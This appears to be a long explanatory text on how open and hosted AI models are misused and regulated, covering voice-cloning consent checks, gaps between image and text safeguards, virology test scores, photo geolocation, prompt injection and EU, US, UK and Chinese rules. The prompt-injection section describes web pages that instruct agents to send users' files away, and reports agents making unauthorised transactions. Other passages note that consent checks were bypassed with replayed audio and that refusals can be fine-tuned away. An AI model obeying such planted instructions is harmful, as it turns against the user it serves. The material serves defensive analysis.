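OpenAI had a voice-cloning system, Voice Engine, well before it let customers clone voices. It used the system for ChatGPT's voice feature in September 2023 and for a public API two months later, in both cases using only the voices of professional actors. In March 2024 it previewed custom voices with a group of testers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024) reports that testers needed the explicit consent of anyone they imitated and had to tell audiences that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and did not let individual users create their own voices.

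OpenAI has since relaxed these limits but not removed them. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to custom voices. Any API customer can now create a voice from a written description, as long as they don't ask for a named person or a child. Only eligible customers can clone a voice from a recording, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. The customer must also upload a second recording of the speaker reading a set consent statement, and the two voices must match. Customers also can't create voices under zero data retention, the arrangement that a virology platform used to hide its customers' requests from Anthropic.

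### Consent checks at other hosted services

Other companies have asked for much less. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), from the non-profit Consumer Reports, found that four of six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only required the user to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Testers cloned a colleague's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew (2025).

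Of the other two services, Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got round this by playing existing audio from a computer, as NBC Miami reported. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which an impostor could fake by cloning the victim's voice on a laxer service and using that clone to read the statement. But anyone who can do this already has a usable clone and gains little from making another. Descript's check may therefore prevent most of the harm that Descript could add, even though it isn't hard to bypass.

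The test covered only six companies, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on the companies' own reports. The companies may also have changed their checks since. The results still matter for marginal risk, because an open-weight cloning model adds much less risk over a hosted service that asks users to tick a box than over OpenAI's current service. However, an open-weight model does remove the account and payment records that could help investigators find the person who made a clone.

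### VibeVoice: what remained after Microsoft withdrew it

Microsoft released its VibeVoice text-to-speech model on 25 August 2025. Anyone could download it and clone a voice from an audio sample. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that it had removed the code after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", which it did not describe.

Copies were already online. vibevoice-community (2025), a volunteer project, had saved the code by 4 September and later added tools for fine-tuning the model on a new voice. The MIT licence allowed both. On 4 September, another user re-uploaded the largest version, which Microsoft no longer offers, according to *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies on Hugging Face.

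Microsoft's withdrawal was also incomplete. In July 2026, its *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face still offered the weights of the smaller cloning model and showed about 35,000 downloads. Someone could combine those weights with the missing code from the volunteers.

Microsoft had built in some precautions, including a spoken statement that AI had generated the audio, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the log doesn't reach Microsoft, and a scammer can cut out the spoken statement with ordinary editing software, though the watermark may be harder to remove.

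Microsoft took a more effective precaution with the live version it published that December. It supplied a set of ready-made voices and left out the part of the system that turns a new recording into a voice. Microsoft (2025) gave deepfake risks as one reason and invited people who needed a custom voice to get in touch. Microsoft had also left a piece of code out of its earlier chatbot DialoGPT, and a skilled developer might be able to build a replacement here too. But the live model is useful without cloning, so most users have no reason to try. It had about 649,000 downloads in July 2026, more than 18 times as many as the cloning model on the same page.

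### Safeguards with and without a provider

The table shows which safeguards depend on a company that controls the model.

| Safeguard | Does it need a provider in control? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the speaker's consent | Yes | Weak checks are easy to fake |
| Preset voices only | Not entirely, since a developer can leave cloning out of a download | Also prevents legitimate cloning |
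| Blocking the voices of public figures | Yes | Does not protect private individuals |
| Watermarks | Mostly, since local users can remove them or choose a model without them | Useless unless someone checks |
| Detectors | No | False alarms, and poor results on unfamiliar systems |
| Calling back on a known number | No | The target has to stay calm enough to do it |

A hosted service could block the cloning of public figures' voices by comparing each uploaded sample with a list of well-known voices. This might have stopped the fake Biden call with little inconvenience to honest customers. But no company can list every private individual's voice, so private individuals depend on consent checks instead.

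Detectors do better than people in tests. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only 84% on speech from systems built on language models, which include many recent open ones. Even at 94.5% accuracy, a detector on a phone network would raise about 580 false alarms for every clone it caught, assuming one call in 10,000 used a clone and the detector was equally accurate on real and fake voices. A bank could still use a detector to decide which large transfers need another check.

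That other check can be simple. The FTC (2026) advises people who get suspicious messages about unpaid tolls to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real. The same method works for a call from a relative or a manager. A bank can also call the customer on the number it already has before it releases a large payment. These checks work equally well against a clone from ElevenLabs, a clone from a downloaded model and a human mimic. They can fail if criminals have taken over the victim's phone number, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about such attacks in 2025.

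Banks can sometimes recover the money even after a victim has sent it. In 2025, an FBI team working with banks froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 fraud cases, according to PPC Land. Most of those cases probably didn't involve cloned voices, but the method can work however the criminal persuaded the victim, provided the victim reports the fraud quickly.

### Giving people their voices back

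Voice cloning can greatly help people who have lost the ability to speak. A speech device with a standard voice lets them communicate, but a clone can make the device sound more like they used to, as Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) note in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. In their listening experiment, clones could sound as real as human voices. That realism helps scammers, but patients would want it too.

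Many other benefits don't require cloning. Screen readers for blind people, customer-service lines and most audiobooks work well with preset voices. A developer could therefore publish a model with preset voices and offer cloning only to vetted users, and most users would lose very little.

OpenAI's consent check requires the speaker to read a statement aloud, which patients who have already lost their speech cannot do. Old recordings of the patient can't replace the statement, because an impostor might have them too. People who expect to lose their voice can record the statement beforehand, and a provider could accept a doctor's confirmation for those who didn't. An open-weight model would let patients or their families make the clone without a company's permission, but a scammer could use the same model on somebody else's recordings.

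## Multimodal input: new ways to ask and new things to ask about

A voice-cloning service takes in a recording to imitate the speaker, whereas most multimodal chatbots take in recordings, photographs or videos to answer questions about them, usually in text. Accepting these inputs affects misuse in two ways. Users can send harmful requests in a form that safeguards built for text may not recognise, and they can ask about things that are very hard to describe in words.

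Better safeguards could solve the first problem, since a developer can train a model to treat a spoken request like the same request in writing. The second problem would remain, because a model that accepts more types of input can do more for everyone, including people who want to cause harm.

### Why a safeguard may miss a picture

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. To make the model accept pictures, developers usually add an encoder, a separate network that divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer then converts these lists into a form that the language model can process alongside words. Speech usually has its own encoder.

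A typed sentence and a photograph of the same sentence reach the language model as different numbers. With enough training on matching examples, the model will respond to both in the same way. But developers often start with a language model that already refuses harmful requests and then train it on pictures, mostly with captions and ordinary questions. This training includes far fewer examples of picture requests that the model should refuse, so the refusals it learned from text may not carry over.

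Filters that read only typed text miss pictures, and requests that combine words and pictures are even harder to screen. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a set of test cases called SIUO, in which the text and the picture are each harmless but become unsafe together. For example, someone might send a photograph of a locked bicycle and ask for the quickest way to open it. A filter that checked the words and the picture separately would flag neither. Some of these cases would be difficult even for a filter that considered both together and interpreted images perfectly, because it couldn't tell whether the sender was a thief or an owner who had lost the key.

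### How large is the gap?

The clearest way to measure the gap is to send a model the same request as text alone and with an image. *CSR-Bench* (2026) did this with five small open models. Four had safety scores 8.6 to 13.8 points lower with the image, while the fifth, MiniCPM-4.5, scored 4.7 points higher. The models' scores on text alone were also poor, so closing the gap would not have made them safe.

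Spoken prompts don't seem to be consistently riskier than written ones. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared spoken and written versions of the same prompts on two open models, Phi4 and Qwen2. Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech and Qwen2 to text, but the differences were small.

Leading hosted models do much better on images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests that combined text and images in requests the model should not fulfil. The model's answers were safe 96.9% to 99.0% of the time, depending on the subject. On hateful content, it scored 97.9% with images and 82.7% in a separate text test, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because OpenAI built the text test from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6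 Astra generally did better on image requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The safety gap between text and image inputs has probably become small for straightforward requests to OpenAI's models, but several small open models still had a clear gap. A more precise estimate is difficult because OpenAI did not report results for the same requests with and without images. Its image scores are also weak evidence of how its models handle a user who keeps looking for a weakness. The type of output may matter more than the type of input. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 8% of the time when the output was text and 33% when it was an image.

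### The Virology Capabilities Test

A student whose cell culture looks wrong under a microscope may not know which detail matters, and so may leave it out of a written question. With image input, the student can send a photograph instead.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether models can help with this kind of practical problem. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio runs the test, which has 322 questions on subjects such as isolating viruses, growing tissue and working out why an experiment failed. Some depend on visual knowledge or on practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. The test leaves out openly hazardous material but concentrates on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses.

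In 2025, expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer version of the test, in which each question lists four to ten statements and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who judged each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right only 21% of the time. At 92% per statement, the figure would be 56%, so a fairly modest advantage on each statement can more than double the score.

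| Model | Questions used | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | Original test, including images | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (closed) | Original test, including images | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Original test, including images | About 54% | 22.1% |
| Beam (open-weight) | Newer version, text only | 52% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Newer version, text only | 56.4% | 21.1% |

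GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a small further improvement a few months later.

GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered different questions, so the table does not show that GLM-5.2 is better. Reflection AI, which develops the open-weight model Beam, tested 13 open models on the 107 questions that need only text. It left out the other 172, or 62% of the newer test, because they require images. The results are good evidence that open models have expert-level knowledge of virology, but they do not show how well those models interpret laboratory photographs.

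Refusals offer little protection here. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions in SecureBio's test, which is reasonable, since a scientist working on a vaccine could ask most of them. Even a filter that understood images perfectly would probably let them through. Safeguards are more useful against openly dangerous requests, though results vary. In a separate SecureBio test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts after its limited release, compared with more than 90% for the best models. It answered 99% of harmless prompts.

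It is less clear how much a high VCT score helps a novice. In the laboratory trial from the summer of 2025, people with language models were no more likely to complete the whole sequence of tasks than people with only the internet. Showing a model a failed experiment might help with the practical work that held participants back. SecureBio's experts found weak evidence for this when they gave GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study and it interpreted both correctly. But an expert had chosen those figures, and a novice's photograph may be blurred or show the wrong thing.

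Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, but not on VCT, so VCT is still useful for comparing models. Researchers could measure the risk from image input more directly by repeating the laboratory trial with one group that can send photographs and another that can only type.

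### Finding where a photograph was taken

A person can also show a model a photograph and ask where it was taken. Journalists and detectives use this to check evidence, and a stalker could use it to find a victim's home.

For years, specialised tools have worked out where a picture was taken by comparing it with a large collection of pictures from known places. They seemed more accurate than general-purpose models until *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a flaw in the tests. In a widely used set of street photographs, 98% of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the tools' reference collection. A tool could therefore find the right place partly by recognising a photographer's camera or habits.

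The researchers separated the photographers and ran the test again. PLONK, the best specialised tool, had named the right country for 73% of the pictures when trained on a random selection of the same size, but its score was only 47% with the photographers separated. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, moved up to first and second place. PLONK had beaten both before the change and lost to both after it, so they must have named the right country for between roughly 47% and 74% of the pictures.

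Knowing the right country would not be enough for a stalker to find someone. The same two models also came first and second on a harder test, which counted only guesses within one kilometre of the true location.

The corrected results show that general-purpose models do better than specialised tools on pictures from new photographers, the kind a stalker would usually have. The models are also much easier to use because they need no collection of reference pictures. Both advantages weaken the argument a developer could have made from the old results, that its chatbot added little marginal risk because better specialised tools already existed.

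If models refused every request to identify where a photograph was taken, they would block many harmless questions, such as which cathedral appears in an old holiday picture. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) tested whether models adjust how precisely they describe a location based on what the picture shows. A model could name the exact site of a public landmark, but for a more sensitive scene, such as a private home, it should name at most the country or city, or decline to answer.

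Four open models gave more detail than human judges considered appropriate in 23% to 44% of their answers, and too little in 9% to 41%. Telling one of them, Llama 3.2, to follow a privacy policy cut the share of answers with too much detail from 41% to 24% but doubled the share with too little to 41%.

Reading the model's internal signals before it answered gave a better compromise. These signals were a more accurate guide to the appropriate level of detail than the finished answers were. When a program used them to make answers more or less detailed, Llama's two error rates fell to 28% and 18%. A provider could build this into its service, but someone who downloads the model to look for a former partner would leave it out.

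### Faces and voices

A face doesn't reveal its owner's name, so to identify a stranger from the face alone, software has to match it with a photograph that already has a name attached. A chatbot may recognise a film star who appeared in thousands of its training pictures, but to identify most people it would need a face-search service or another clue, such as a name badge.

Large searches also produce false matches. A program that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people would return about 50 wrong people when comparing a stranger's face with 50 million others. An agent could narrow these down by checking where each person lives or works. This would make the search more useful to a stalker, but it could also lead the stalker to someone who just looks like the victim.

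Identifying a speaker works in much the same way, by comparing a voice with recordings of known people. Judging emotion doesn't require those recordings, but it is less certain, because someone who is just tired or has a cold may sound upset. A fraudster might not need much accuracy, since even a rough signal that the person on the phone was hesitating could help an automated caller apply pressure at the right moment.

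Providers have restricted some of these uses. When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 in 2023, it trained the model to decline to name people from their faces, and it added a similar rule for voices when it introduced GPT-4o's voice feature in 2024. Such rules also limit help for blind users, who may want to know which of their friends is in a photograph. The rules protect people only from users of the services that adopt them. Someone with an open model can train the refusal away, and face-search websites can identify people without a chatbot.

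### Instructions from somebody other than the user

An AI agent that books a trip or answers email has to read material that strangers wrote. A web page might contain a sentence telling any agent that reads it to send the user's files to a certain address. If the agent follows this instruction, whoever wrote the page has taken control of it without having an account. This is called indirect prompt injection. The instruction can also be in a document, a picture or anything else the agent sees on the screen.

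In this attack, the user is the victim and someone else is the wrongdoer, so it counts as misuse under NIST's definition but doesn't fit Google DeepMind's definition well.

The difference also changes which safeguards work. Identity checks and bans do little, since the account belongs to an honest customer. Refusal training may not help either, because the instruction can be harmless in itself, such as a request to send a file, and the problem is who gave it. The agent has to treat the contents of a page as information and follow instructions only from the user and the developer.

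Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests on connectors, which link a chatbot to services such as email, GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 56% of attacks and GPT-5.2 Instant resisted 99%. On a harder set of automated attacks, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, reducing successful attacks from 377 in 10,000 to 21. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

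An attacker who keeps trying still has a chance of succeeding. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks developed by people in its competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can also put the same instruction on a page that thousands of agents will visit, so even a very low success rate may be worthwhile.

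OpenAI also tested agents on a simulated message board that encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

Since no model resists every attack, developers also limit what a misled agent can do. They can give it access only to the files it needs, and make it ask the user before it spends money or sends a message. OpenAI tested such a confirmation rule on difficult office tasks, where ambiguous instructions could mislead an agent. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7% of tests, down from 38%. However, users may start approving requests without reading them, especially if the agent asks too often.

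Open weights are less of a problem here than for misuse by the user, because a company that runs an agent on its own computers wants to protect itself from hostile web pages and will normally leave the filters on. But an attacker can download the same model and practise attacks on it unseen.

### Screening each kind of input

A provider can check every picture, recording and video that users send to a hosted model, but this takes more work than checking text. Suppose a classifier needs a fifth of a second to check one picture. Checking one frame per second of a ten-minute video would mean checking 600 frames, which would take two minutes of computing. Spreading the work over 60 chips would cut the wait to two seconds but would not reduce the total computing. Checking fewer frames would take less computing but might miss a short scene.

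Live speech leaves even less time for checks, because a check that takes one second would cause a noticeable pause before every reply. A provider could let the model start speaking and interrupt it if the check finds a problem, but the user would already have heard part of the answer.

One classifier for all types of input would be simpler than a separate one for each. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes such a classifier for text, images, video and audio. When it was trained on three of these types at a time and tested on the fourth, much of what it learned carried over. This approach may therefore help with types of input that have few harmful examples to train on.

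The results for audio were still mediocre. OmniGuard scored 65.1% on audio when trained without any audio and 64.6% when trained with some. The score combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a classifier at 65% on both would score 65%. A provider might use such a classifier to choose recordings for a closer check, but it would be a poor basis for banning customers.

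Screening is optional for anyone who downloads a multimodal model. A school or hospital can download a classifier and run it alongside the model, and most organisations would have good reason to do so, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave out screening for every kind of input. The gap between text and image safeguards hardly matters to that person, because fine-tuning can also remove the model's refusals for both.

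### Would converting everything to text help?

If safeguards work best on text, a provider could turn every input into text first. Software would transcribe speech, copy any words in images and describe the rest of each image. An ordinary text filter would then check the result.

There is some evidence that replacing images with written descriptions makes models behave more safely. *SafeMT* (2025) did this in a safety test and asked the models the original questions again. Every model except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision behaved more safely with the descriptions. Part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising harmful requests more easily in words. But a description also leaves out details, so a model may sometimes have been safer only because it had less information.

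Converting input to text works well for a photograph of a typed page, where the words carry nearly all the meaning, but less well when the important information is hard to put into words. A transcript of a phone call loses the speaker's tone and apparent age, and it may not show that a second person was prompting them. The description "a brick house with a blue door" sounds harmless, but the photograph itself may be enough to find the address. Describing a video in enough detail to avoid such losses would be slow and expensive.

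The description can also be wrong. The program that writes it is usually an AI model with its own encoder, so it may miss the same things as the model it is supposed to protect. Instructions hidden in a picture could also mislead it.

The provider then has to decide whether to give the main model the original picture or only the description. If the model receives the picture, it may act on details that the filter never received. Sending only the description means that both work from the same information, but the user loses much of the benefit of sending a picture. The student with the strange cell culture would again depend on someone noticing and describing the right detail.

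A provider could reasonably use both methods, checking extracted text with its best text filter and the original input with a classifier that can interpret it. For low-risk services that need only the words, such as a tool that summarises scanned letters, it could convert everything to text and discard the images.

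## What guidance and law require now

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, but governments and industry groups have begun to set out what companies should do and, in some cases, what they must do. Voluntary guidance mostly varies with the release method and barely covers modality. Most of the laws vary with modality rather than release method, because they target a kind of content, such as fake nudes, regardless of how someone made it.

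### NIST's draft on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary draft guidelines have seven objectives. A developer should identify how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft if necessary, measure the risk, add safeguards before release, watch for and respond to misuse after release, and disclose how it did all this.

The objectives are the same for every release method, but some of the advice under them depends on how much access users will get. For example, the institute recommends testing safeguards with a red team, a group that acts as attackers. The developer should find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds, from limited API use to possession of the weights. If the team succeeds only with the weights, API access may be safe enough even though a public download would not be. Keeping the weights private offers little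 protection if the team can succeed through the API.

Before each release, the developer should consider how many people would gain access and at what level, and estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If the risk is too high, the developer can add safeguards, delay the release or choose a more limited one. The institute also suggests a margin of safety to allow for what attackers will learn after the release. The margin should be larger when the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. By that reasoning, published weights usually need a larger margin, since attackers can keep improving their methods and the developer cannot respond.

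NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is a second draft, revised to be more useful to developers of open models. It suggests offering a model through an API before publishing the weights, to learn about the model's effects. It says developers that have published weights should give people a way to report misuse, work with hosting sites against versions meant for misuse, and plan for incidents in which they cannot reduce access to the model. It advises hosting sites and app stores mainly to write terms of service that discourage misuse and to monitor whether users follow them.

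The draft covers modality in much less detail. The institute names CSAM and NCII as current harms and offers one practical suggestion for measuring them. A developer cannot ethically test a video generator by making CSAM, so it could instead test how well the model makes explicit videos of adults, which would give partial evidence. But the two long appendices that apply the guidelines to particular harms cover only chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse. The first describes three types of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, a trained scientist and a lone actor with little expertise. The draft has no similar profile for a teenager using a nudify app or a fraudster using a cloned voice. Its size threshold also excludes small image generators.

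The draft may never become final. The comment period ended on 15 March 2025, and NIST's list of updates in December 2026 did not include a final version. The institute wrote the draft partly to carry out an executive order that President Trump revoked five days after the draft's release. The institute became CAISI in June 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

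CAISSI is now working on the narrower question of how to evaluate uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have a model's help. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices measured this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Better uplift studies would be useful for any release decision, but their results depend on which version of the model the participants use. If classifiers block half of the participants' questions, the study will provide little evidence of what the same people could do with a downloaded copy that never refuses.

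### Partnership on AI's checklists

Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Developers using its *Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) select a level of model capability, from narrow and specialised to "frontier", and a type of release, from closed to open. They then get a checklist for that combination.

The guidance is more cautious about more capable models. For frontier models, it recommends staged release and restricted access until the developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate. When Boucher, who writes a personal blog, tried the combination of a frontier model and open access, the recommendation was to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", which Boucher summarised as a politely worded "don't do that". For less capable models, the guidance treats open release as normal and offers advice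 on doing it responsibly.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), last updated, it seems, in November 2024, covers advanced open models. Companion versions cover frontier models behind a restricted API and frontier models that a company uses only in its own products. The version for open models discusses everyone who handles a model after its release. A company that fine-tunes the model, a site that hosts it and a business that builds an app on it can each prevent some misuse that the original developer cannot. Partnership on AI (2024) also lists baseline practices for frontier models, such as forecasting a model's abilities before development, testing smaller versions first and trying the model in limited settings before full deployment.

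The guidance treats modality mainly as a sign of capability. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* gives "extremely large multimodal models" as an example of frontier models, and it urges caution about releasing such models openly partly because they may have modalities nobody has tested enough in use. This makes sense for a new kind of model whose effects are unknown, but it is less helpful for Stable Diffusion, which is neither new nor extremely large. The organisation says that it does not equate risk with size or generality alone, so a developer could still decide that a small image generator deserves extra care, but the two choices that determine the checklist would not prompt the developer to do so.

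### Lower danger thresholds for open weights

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is the most specific of the three about open weights. Tse and colleagues adapted an earlier framework for frontier models, which relied on controls such as checking users' identities and filtering what they send. Those controls need a provider between the user and the model, so the new framework has to do without them. It assesses a release along four dimensions:

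- Deployment environment covers where and how people use the model. An API provider can set some of these conditions, but a downloaded model can end up in a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom.
- Threat source covers who or what might cause harm. The framework describes four groups of users, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. An open release reaches all four at once.
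- Enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
- Societal resilience is how well society can prevent, withstand and recover from the harm, for example through software patches and screening of DNA orders.

A release crosses a danger threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. Tse and colleagues intend this as an overall judgement and give no formula.

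Open weights get lower thresholds because nothing outside the model reduces the risk. Suppose that a model without safeguards would contribute to 100 serious incidents a year, and that the safeguards on a hosted service would prevent 95% of them. A developer willing to accept ten incidents could offer the model through an API, with five expected incidents, but could not publish the weights. It could publish only a weaker model that would contribute to ten incidents or fewer without safeguards. The limit on harm is the same in both cases, but an open-weight model reaches it at a lower level of capability. The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, which leaves a lot to the developer's judgement.

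The assessment places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided the risk is acceptable even for versions altered to remove the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving access to vetted researchers or offering an API while it decides whether to publish. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosting sites, software firms and other outsiders to limit the damage.

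The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. A staged release that ends in a public download does not reduce the final risk unless something improves in the meantime. Defenders might repair the flaws the model can exploit, or further tests might show that the model belonged in the green zone. But the framework requires a new evaluation of the affected parts whenever the release method changes, so an API launch should not automatically lead to a download.

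Including resilience means the same model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next. It could also be acceptable in one country and not in another, but published weights reach every country at once. A developer that judges resilience by the best-defended companies in its own country will underestimate the risk to everyone else.

Like the NIST draft, the framework focuses on frontier models. Its danger thresholds cover areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation, but not intimate images. It discusses images, audio and video mainly as content that needs a label.

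### The EU AI Act's exemptions for open models

The EU's AI Act, the broadest of the laws discussed here, distinguishes between release methods. Since August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and basic information about the model.

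This exemption depends on the licence. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it places extra restrictions on companies with many users. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 has a clause on very large companies, so it may not qualify even though anyone can download the model.

The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Tse and colleagues note that developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open. These duties can improve a release decision because they force the developer to look for dangerous abilities. But they apply to the developer, and fining the developer does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

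The threshold is the same for every modality, but in practice it catches language models. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed about 1.7 × 10²³ operations in that time, less than one-fiftieth of the threshold. Computing power is a rough guide to whether a model might help with hacking, but a very poor guide to whether people will use it to make fake nudes.

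Someone who modifies a model can become responsible for it as a developer, but only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest that a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning an image generator on 30 photographs of a neighbour takes a tiny fraction of that, so it would not bring any of a developer's duties.

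### Rules on intimate images and child abuse material

The EU addressed that kind of misuse in 2026 by adding a separate ban to the AI Act. Since 2 December, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make CSAM or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the text lawmakers agreed in May, the ban covers selling or offering a system made for this purpose, offering a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and using a system to make them. It therefore applies to nudify apps and to general-purpose services with weak safeguards, such as Grok at the start of 2026.

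The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so the ban still applies to the operator of a nudify app who builds it on an open model or publishes its code. What the ban requires of a developer that publishes a general-purpose image model is less clear. Fine-tuning can undo a filter on the training data, so regulators will have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is a "reasonable" measure. If they decide it isn't, publishing any capable image model in the EU could become very difficult.

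The AI Act also does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law governs cases such as a teenager making a fake nude at home. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share manipulated intimate images without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 focuses on publication, making it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, including a realistic AI fake, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal requirements.

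The law binds the person who posts the picture and the platform that carries it, so it works the same way whether the picture came from a hosted service or a downloaded model. That is a considerable advantage over rules for developers, but the law applies only once someone publishes the picture or threatens to. The removal duty covers only visual material, so the victim of a cloned voice can't use it. As worded, it also doesn't let a woman make a hosting site take down a model fine-tuned to portray her, because a model file is not an image.

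British law applies earlier. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This is the clearest case of a law that applies to a downloaded model, since having the file on a home computer can be a crime even if its owner never runs it. The offence covers a version adapted for abuse but not the general-purpose model it came from. Police still have to find the file, which is difficult when offenders trade models on dark web forums and run them offline.

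The same Act lets the government authorise organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM. Without that permission, a developer testing its own safeguards could have committed a crime. For images of adults, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Unlike the American law, it applies even if nobody shares the image.

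Fewer rules specifically address cloned voices. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls apply to AI-generated voices. The ruling applies to callers, whichever model they used, but not to the developers of voice-cloning systems. Prosecutors rely on ordinary fraud laws for most other voice fraud.

### Labelling duties in the EU and China

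Labelling is the one area where the law covers nearly every kind of output. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems already on the market got a short transition period. The exemption for open-source systems does not apply here either.

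The Act also requires businesses and other organisations that use such systems to disclose that an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must disclose that text is AI-generated only if it is published to inform people about matters of public interest and no person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The French agency that filled fake news sites with AI-written articles could probably have avoided this duty by having an editor approve each one.

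The duty to mark content falls on providers of AI systems, and weights alone are usually a model, not yet a system. If a start-up in Berlin downloads an open image model and turns it into an app, the start-up has to add the marks. The model's developer can help by supplying a working watermark but cannot control whether the start-up uses it.

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and apply to more of the parties involved. A service that generates content must add a visible or audible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the service. An audio label can be a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers whether content is confirmed, likely or suspected to be AI-generated. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling. Users must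 declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or provide tools for doing so.

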